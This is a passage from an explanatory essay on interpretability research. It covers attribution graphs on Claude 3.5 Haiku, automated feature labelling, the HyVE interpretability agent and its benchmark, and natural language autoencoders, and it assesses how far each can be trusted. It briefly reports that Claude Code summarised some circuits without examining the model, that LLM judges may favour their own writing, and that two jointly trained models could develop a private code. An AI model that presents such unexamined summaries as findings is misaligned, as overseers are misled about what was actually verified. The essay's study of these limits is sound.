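The circuit for the Mary sentence consists of whole attention heads, and Wang and colleagues had to work out by hand what each one does on a single type of sentence. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which are made of much smaller parts called features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

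People chose the names of the boxes in these graphs, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and decided what belongs in each box. Those names make the graphs look much closer to an explanation than a list of attention heads does.

### From prompt to graph

The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to name because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are features. Each feature reads the model's activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while using few features at a time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

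Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a fairly rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, about twice that for the research model.

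Two corrections make the copy give exactly the same output as the original model on a particular prompt. Error nodes add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and the attention patterns are taken from the original model and held fixed. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two work the same way inside.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

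effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight of the connection from A to B

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. The effects from all features, error nodes and words of the prompt add up to that feature's total input. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them.

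The researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. To estimate a node's influence, they multiply the strengths of the arrows along each path from the node to the output, then add up the products. Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features still in the graph, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as they remove more nodes.

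| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are too many for most readers, so someone groups them by hand into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, where the model has to abbreviate "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three features go into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

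The researchers didn't measure whether the groups are coherent, and leave readers to judge that. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about math. That is reasonable for researchers looking for ideas to test, but it means a regulator who receives one of these diagrams won't have a faithfulness score like the one Wang and colleagues reported.

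### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

The graph contains both a route to "Austin" through "Texas" and a direct one. In the first, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which together promote "say Austin". In the second, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

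The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

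Inhibition, like ablation, can change an answer just by damaging the model, but damage alone seems unlikely to produce the capital of California. The swap therefore supports the claim that Haiku uses a representation of the state to choose the city. It doesn't show how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the direct one.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Other choices made the results more likely to agree with the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. The technique also guarantees some agreement between graph and model, because it holds activations in the earlier layers at the values the researchers set. For that reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the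 model's output.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The published examples come from that quarter and capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A company that has to explain any decision a customer contests can't choose its examples this way.

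The largest gap is attention. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, not that the model picked it because it had followed "Aunt" before.

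A graph of the Mary sentence would presumably have the same problem, because the S-inhibition heads work by steering attention. It might show "Mary" promoting "say Mary" but not why the model didn't choose John. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Error nodes can hide how a model arrived at a response. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in jumbled spelling and capitals, it refused. But almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is unfortunate because regulators would often ask about unusual inputs like this one.

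The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why Haiku invented an answer requires knowing why those features were off, but the graph omits inactive features by default.

Finally, the replacement model can respond to changes differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change to both models, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers, so a short chain of arrows in the graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

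### What a feature's label predicts

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and checking which next words it makes more likely. They increasingly give this job to a language model because there are thousands of features to name.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score such labels. One language model writes a label, and another uses it to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. This is a sensible test of whether the label describes when the feature is active, but it provides little evidence of what the feature does.

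A label can fit every passage researchers examine and still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Haiku that detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Judging only from passages that activated it, they first labelled it "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 always followed. Both labels predict the same activations on those passages. The researchers corrected the mistake by running all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100 and seeing that 7 + 8 didn't activate the feature. There is no complete list of inputs to test for features about refusals or medical advice.

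*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B that could be mislabelled from the Dallas prompt alone. The feature was most active there on the word "is", which suggests the label "the word *is*". On five other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and at all these positions the word "capital" belonged next. The feature seems to promote "capital", and "is" happened to be the word before it.

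A label can score well even if the model has learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that automated label scores can be similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. Features of a random network can presumably still respond to particular words, which makes them easy to label, but they don't help the network do anything useful.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that labels based on top-activating passages also assume that the text right around a unit's activation is enough to explain it. But in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. *ADAG* instead labels neurons by which input words caused the activation and which possible next words the activation made more or less likely. A second model then has to predict those effects from the label, which is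 harder if the label only names what tends to be nearby.

### Automating the boxes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that understanding one graph takes one to two hours, plus time for validation. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), with an interface hosted by Neuronpedia. Outside researchers have since tried to automate this interpretation. Birardi and Paulo (2025, revised June 2026) group features by how they respond to a few test prompts, a method they call probe prompting. ADAG groups neurons by their causes and effects. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ask a language model to sort the feature descriptions.

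All three teams ran some checks that leave the model alone and others that intervene on it. Only the interventions are causal evidence.

| Method | Checks without intervention | Checks with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | How much influence passes through the groups | Swapping groups between prompts, compared with random and high-influence features |
| ADAG | A language model predicts causes and effects from the label | Removing or doubling groups |
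| Patel and colleagues | A language model matches descriptions and passages to groups | Removing or doubling the group for the intermediate step |

None of these checks asks whether a human reader understands the result.

#### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo have a language model write four or five prompts that resemble the original but vary its content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They record where each feature is most active on each prompt, then use fixed rules to assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a specific word, responding to a family of related words, encoding a relationship, or promoting a particular output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace every assignment to the rule that produced it. However, Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules on pilot examples and haven't measured how sensitive the results are to the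 rules' thresholds.

They tested the groups with 44,596 interventions modelled on the Sacramento swap. Each one suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified those for another to see whether the model would switch to the second answer.

| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps, labelled groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
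| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and in their distribution over layers. Birardi and Paulo also tried using the most influential features in the graph, which worked for only 4.2% of the state pairs. These results are strong evidence that the groups contain features relevant to their names, at least on the first two questions.

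The success rates are best cases, though. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best attempt. They also ran a search for the random features. Some combinations amplify the features for the new answer directly, so a success doesn't always show that the model uses the intermediate step. The experiment also confirms that suppression is weak evidence, since on three of the four questions random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did but rarely led to the intended new one.

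For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo could compare their automated groups with hand-made ones. They tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. Their groups succeeded for 40 states, about the same as the 38 for the hand-made groups. No random set succeeded. The hand-made graph used 21 features in total, while the automated one used 458.

#### ADAG

ADAG works with ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, Arora and colleagues calculate how much every input word contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. The method groups two neurons together only if they are similar in both respects. Otherwise a neuron that promotes "Austin" could be grouped with one that suppresses it, and a single label would have to describe both. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing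 effects, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods.

Arora and colleagues compared automated labels with an expert's for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. A language model used each label to predict the group's causes and effects. For causes, the average correlation was 0.77 with the automated labels and 0.78 with the expert's. For effects, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65, respectively. But the automated labels had an advantage because they were the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same kind of score.

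The interventions on the Dallas prompt mostly support the labels. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas". Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. "Austin" still came first, which suggests either that the group is missing some neurons or that Llama also has a shortcut.

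Arora and colleagues then used ADAG on a case closer to a product problem. When a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills and can't remember which to take next, Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 responses. The researchers grouped the neurons involved, labelled the groups automatically, and either removed or doubled them.

| Automatic label | Harmful advice with group removed | Harmful advice with group doubled |
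|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" fits its group, since it names a safeguard and removing the group made the model far more dangerous. "Medication safety deflection" also sounds like a safeguard, but removing that group eliminated the harmful advice. "Unsafe pill advice framing" sounds like a source of harm, yet removing that group doubled the harmful advice.

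Across about 150 variants of the prompt, the "medication safety deflection" group contributed more where harmful advice was rarer, as its label suggests. But this is a correlation, and the intervention gave the opposite result. In a similar case, Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group may be responsible for following instructions in general. A product manager who read only the labels might ask engineers to strengthen the "safety deflection" neurons, which would leave the product no better or slightly worse.

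#### Sorting by language model

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five passages and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

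Two tests compared the groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick, from ten passages, the five that activate a feature in the group.

| Groups | Correct features | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
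| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automated groups are as interpretable as the human ones. That seems fair for the test with passages, where the scores are nearly equal. The test with feature descriptions probably favours the automated groups, because a language model formed them from the same kind of descriptions. People also group features by their role in the prompt, as with the words that start with D, and a description of a single feature may not mention that role. The 93.4% may also be inflated because the wrong options are features that the method left ungrouped. Once the method has sorted every feature it considers relevant, the remaining ones are easier to tell apart from the grouped ones. Neither test measures whether the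 groups affect the model's answer.

Patel and colleagues used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed the relevant features in two, and the pruned graph for the third didn't contain any. Removing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

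The 97% result means that the method rarely misses an intermediate step when the graph contains one. Only one graph lacked the step, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the method would report a step that isn't there. This matters because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and could infer Texas from Dallas without using the graph. The questions are also easy to annotate. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that Ameisen and colleagues had found.

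Low-effort annotation may be more useful for finding things to investigate. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had another language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. One was for "the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and when Gemma kept writing, it named a river.

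### From 1,182 features to one sentence

The Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B is a good case for measuring what is lost in each simplification, because Birardi and Paulo report figures for both the hand-made and the automated groups.

| Stage | What is left | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 1,182 features | Why attention moved information where it did, and whatever the features couldn't reconstruct |
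| Supernodes | 21 features in five groups by hand, or 458 in eight groups automatically | Routes outside the groups, which carry 70% of the influence from prompt to answer in the hand-made version and 47% in the automated one |
| Labels | A few short names | Differences between the features in a group |
| Sentence | "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital of Texas." | Every other route, and Gemma's confidence in "Austin", which was only 30% |

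Some of these losses are harmless. One of the features in Haiku's "Texas" group responds to texts about Texan law and government, but readers don't need to know that to understand the answer. Losing the other routes is more serious. Readers will take "worked out" to mean that the model reached its answer by reasoning, but the grouped features in the hand-made graph carry less than a third of the influence. In Haiku, "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" directly. Other diagrams may fit equally well, as Chen and colleagues found for the Mary task.

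A more accurate sentence about Haiku would be:

> The model's answer depended at least partly on identifying the state as Texas. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. The model also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and we don't know how much each route contributed.

This is three times as long as the original, but it mentions only what someone tested, and it doesn't need the word "feature".

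Even this version could mislead a product manager choosing a model for a travel app. She might assume that a model that identifies the state first will usually get the capital right. Patel and colleagues' 100 questions included some that Gemma answered incorrectly, and their method found the intermediate step in nearly all of them. To learn how often the model names the wrong capital, she would have to ask it about a few hundred cities and count the mistakes.

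## Agents that explain circuits with known answers

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 chooses "Mary", or how much Gemma relies on Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. Researchers can test an explanation of either model, but they have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so when two explanations disagree it is often unclear which is wrong. Writing the explanation first and then building a model to fit it mostly solves this problem.

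Khan and colleagues used models of this kind for AgenticInterpBench, a June 2026 benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components and a written answer for what each component does. They used it to test an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can run code. Unlike Mahale's language model, which only put existing results into words, HyVE also plans and runs the experiments.

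### Building a model from its explanation

The benchmark's running example is a model that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. A short program can do this by marking each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averaging the marks up to the current position.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. Operations on single positions, such as marking the x's, become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions, such as averaging the marks, become attention heads. The compiler sets every weight according to the program, so each component's function is known.

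Compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones, though. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored in its own part of the activation. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same steps as the compiled ones.

Suppose both models read c, x, a, but the researchers replace the output of the MLP that marks the x's with its output for c, b, a. The compiled model now reports 0, 0, 0, and training penalises the new model if it reports anything else. Training also penalises the new model if a similar swap *outside* the circuit changes its answer. When Gupta and colleagues left out that penalty, components outside the circuit also affected the new model's answers.

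Khan and colleagues then traced each component back to the program step it implements, described it in a sentence and gave it one of five role tags.

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at a single position | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
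| Indicator | Detects a property of a single token | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

These answers are more reliable about what a component computes than about how, because they come from the program, and training leaves the model some freedom in how to implement it. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate activations no longer matched the original's, apparently because it encoded positions differently. In Gupta and colleagues' models, setting components outside the circuit to zero changes some outputs. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although zeroing is an unreliable test.

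Models with known answers are also hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that the same training, applied to 30 more programs, produced only 8 usable models. In 21 cases, the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

### HyVE on the running-fraction model

HyVE receives a few example inputs and outputs, a list of the circuit's components, and access to the model. It has to work out the task itself. Khan and colleagues show each step of its work on the MLP that marks the x's, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as HyVE's underlying language model.

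HyVE first wrote and ran code to record the MLP's output for different letters. It found that the output for x was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 apart from each other. HyVE therefore hypothesized that the MLP detects whether a letter is an x.

HyVE tested the hypothesis with activation patching. It replaced the MLP's output for an x with the output for another letter, which had about 97% of the effect of changing the letter itself. The reverse swap had about 99% of the effect, so HyVE accepted the hypothesis. If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

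HyVE receives the five role tags only after it has examined every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses. It classified the MLP as an indicator and described it almost exactly as the reference answer does. Finally, it summarised the whole circuit, correctly stating that the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are x's.

### Scores for four language models

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on the full benchmark with four language models. Explaining a circuit cost $0.40 on average with Gemini, $0.92 with GPT-5.4 and $1.76 with Claude.

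| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A component description earns 1 point if it is correct, half a point if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The other rows are simple proportions.

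The tag scores overstate how well HyVE identified what each component does. HyVE has access to the component's type (MLP or attention head), which alone rules out two or three of the five tags. A rule that calls every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would score 0.64 without running any experiments. Qwen, a much smaller model than the others, scores only slightly higher. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best model earned only 59% of the available points for them.

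### Correct summaries of misunderstood circuits

Gemini described 83% of the tasks correctly, well above its score for components. This is possible because HyVE can work out the task from input-output examples rather than from the components. For the summary, HyVE is instructed to use both, and to give the examples priority if the mechanisms conflict with them. It is also instructed to check the description against at least two examples and leave those checks out of its final answer.

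These instructions probably make the task descriptions more accurate. But a conflict between the components and the examples is a sign that HyVE has misunderstood a component, and someone who reads only the summary won't learn about the conflict.

The attention head in the running-fraction model shows how this can happen. In one description, HyVE correctly stated that the head computes the running fraction, but added that it attends preferentially to the x's. In the program, the head attends equally to every position so far. For c, x, a, equal attention to the marks 0, 1 and 0 gives the correct answer, 1/3. If the head gave half its attention to the x and a quarter to each of the other letters, the average would be 1/2. The description therefore counts as only partly correct, but "the model reports the fraction of x's so far" is a correct summary either way.

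An agent can even write a correct summary of a model without examining it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed sequence of steps. HyVE and Claude Code each described about 77% of the tasks correctly. But Claude Code intervened on the model being studied in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

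Such a summary may be enough for a product manager if someone has checked it on more than a handful of examples. A regulator who asks how the model reaches its answers would need the component descriptions and the experiments behind them.

### Language models as judges

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored HyVE's component and task descriptions against the reference answers. Khan and colleagues kept the lower score because they consider it worse to credit a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one.

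Both judges were also among the models under test, and language models can favour their own writing. The task description scores show a slight sign of this, as GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions 0.73 while Gemini gave the same descriptions 0.67. But the two judges ranked the four models in the same order, and only the lower of their two scores was kept, so neither judge could raise its own result.

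Two graduate students also scored the output for 10 tasks with 17 components, without knowing which model had written what. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What they scored | Agreement between the students | Agreement between students and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
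| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Plans for validating a hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The judges are good enough for the first two rows, where they can compare a description with a written reference answer. The plans have no reference answer, and even the students often disagreed about them, so Khan and colleagues left them out of the official scores. Judges would have the same difficulty with a deployed model, which also has no reference answers.

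The judge's task also affects the results. Haklay and colleagues, who built a similar agent, had GPT-5 match each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. This test is more lenient, since an explanation with a false detail can still be closest to the right description.

### Where the agents fail

HyVE's hypotheses were mostly reasonable. For each of the three commercial models, a rater judged that 16 of 17 hypotheses followed fully from what HyVE had observed. For Qwen, 7 of 17 did, and the rest usually included details that it hadn't observed.

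Most of the failures came during validation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the students gave GPT-5.4's validation plans 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. The students often disagreed, so these scores are rough. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't carry them out, because almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as wrongly shaped arrays or off-by-one positions, which seem likely to become rarer as models improve.

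A weak test is harder to notice than a crash. One plan for the attention head in the running-fraction model was to ablate it and see how the output changed. Ablation can show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all positions or mostly to the x's. HyVE could therefore have counted its mistaken description as validated after an experiment that ran without errors.

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its validation stage. The score for component descriptions fell by 0.07 with Claude, 0.06 with Gemini and only 0.01 with the other two models, which is too small to mean much. They argue that validation is still necessary because an untested description is a guess even when it is correct. That is a good argument for testing, but the small drops suggest that HyVE's tests don't yet catch many mistakes.

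Khan and colleagues recommend that incomplete and failed experiments stay visible to human reviewers. The same could apply to summaries for other readers. If ablating the attention head did change the answer, a summary of the running-fraction model might read:

> The model outputs the share of letters so far that are x's. One part of it marks each x, and swapping that part's output changed the answer as expected. Another part combines the marks. Switching it off changed the answer, but we haven't tested how it combines them.

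### Recalling and guessing the answer

A circuit with a known answer is a poor test if the agent has memorized the answer. Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, which could describe the circuit for the Mary sentence from memory, down to the numbers of individual heads. GPT-5, which they used as the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. Khan and colleagues excluded this task from their benchmark for that reason.

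Memorisation is easy to overlook. Claude could have recited most of the answer, but during its analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and it made mistakes.

Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to test whether it used them at all. Its accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it wasn't working from memory alone. With less noise, accuracy fell only slightly. Claude may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

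Guessing is a separate problem, because a model can guess an answer it has never seen. In another task, a model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit for this task, but often described an algorithm much like the published one.

AgenticInterpBench probably doesn't rule this out. Its circuits have fewer than two components on average, and there are few sensible ways to divide the computation of a running fraction between one MLP and one attention head. That program is also the main example in Lindner and colleagues' 2023 paper, so a language model may well have been trained on text about it. HyVE's success on it illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that the agent can discover something new.

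### Arithmetic in a naturally trained model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that nobody had designed, which Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Other researchers published the circuit after the reported training cutoffs of the language models HyVE used, so those models are unlikely to have recalled it. But the researchers hadn't described every component, so the "known" answers are again expert judgements, which Khan and colleagues based on experiments with 99 sums.

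Five of the ten components are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final position, and one MLP contributes to the calculation. The other four look relevant but have little effect. For example, when the researchers converted the output of the MLP in layer 31 directly into scores for the next token, the correct sum was among the top five in 57% of cases. But ablating this MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

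Three people rated HyVE's descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score on Llama | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

As on the benchmark, a partly correct description earns half a point in the Llama scores. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because language models assign the benchmark scores and the lower judgement is used.

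With Claude, HyVE handled a backup head well, the kind of component that complicated Mahale's results. It first proposed that head 16.1 carries the third number and that accuracy would fall without it. Accuracy didn't fall, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head matters only when two other heads carrying the same number are missing. Ablating all three confirmed this. In Khan and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy was 41% without the other two heads and 12% without all three.

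Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its output was related to the answer. HyVE's standard instructions may have encouraged this, since they state that every listed component is causally relevant, which is false for four of these ten. Even so, the other two models did much better. A company that chose its agent by the benchmark's description scores would have picked Gemini, which got seven of the ten components wrong.

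Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that a good score on built circuits may not predict a good score on other circuits. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, which seems right. An agent that can't explain a circuit with two components shouldn't be used to explain a payments app, and an agent that passes that test may still fail on the app. HyVE also started with the list of components in both of Khan and colleagues' experiments, but for a deployed model, someone would have to find the circuit first.

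Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no reference answers. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see whether the model's predictions change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups of heads for the Mary sentence scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. Haklay and colleagues call the check a proof of concept. It tests only whether the agent grouped the right heads together, so a group of name movers would get the same score even if the agent described them as heads that suppress names.

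## Models trained to describe their own activations

Researchers can train a language model to turn activations directly into English, rather than explaining a circuit component by component as HyVE does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes one version of this approach. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes the activation at one token and returns four or five short passages about it.

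A product manager could read a model's written description of its own activations without help, but she would need help to understand a list of attention heads. Whether she should believe the description depends on how researchers trained the model.

### From activation to text and back

Nobody has correct descriptions of activations to train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation, which is a list of numbers, into a description in words. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce those numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained enough information to do so.

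The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent one of the prompt's tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. For the main Claude NLAs, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model.

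Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because they have never received one before. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at a random point and lists what a language model would most likely be using there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the target is doing.

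The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive high rewards. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor trains at the same time on the text the verbalizer produces.

This reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the word choices it would have made after the warm start (a Kullback–Leibler, or KL, penalty). The penalty keeps the descriptions in fluent English but doesn't affect their accuracy. They also tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information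 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. The FVE would be 0 if the reconstructor always returned the mean, and 1 if it reconstructed both activations perfectly.

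The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. But a reconstructor can score in this range without a description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one for the small open model Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA on the same model. An NLA could therefore get much of its score by quoting the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that theirs sometimes quotes whole sentences.

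### Case studies and their checks

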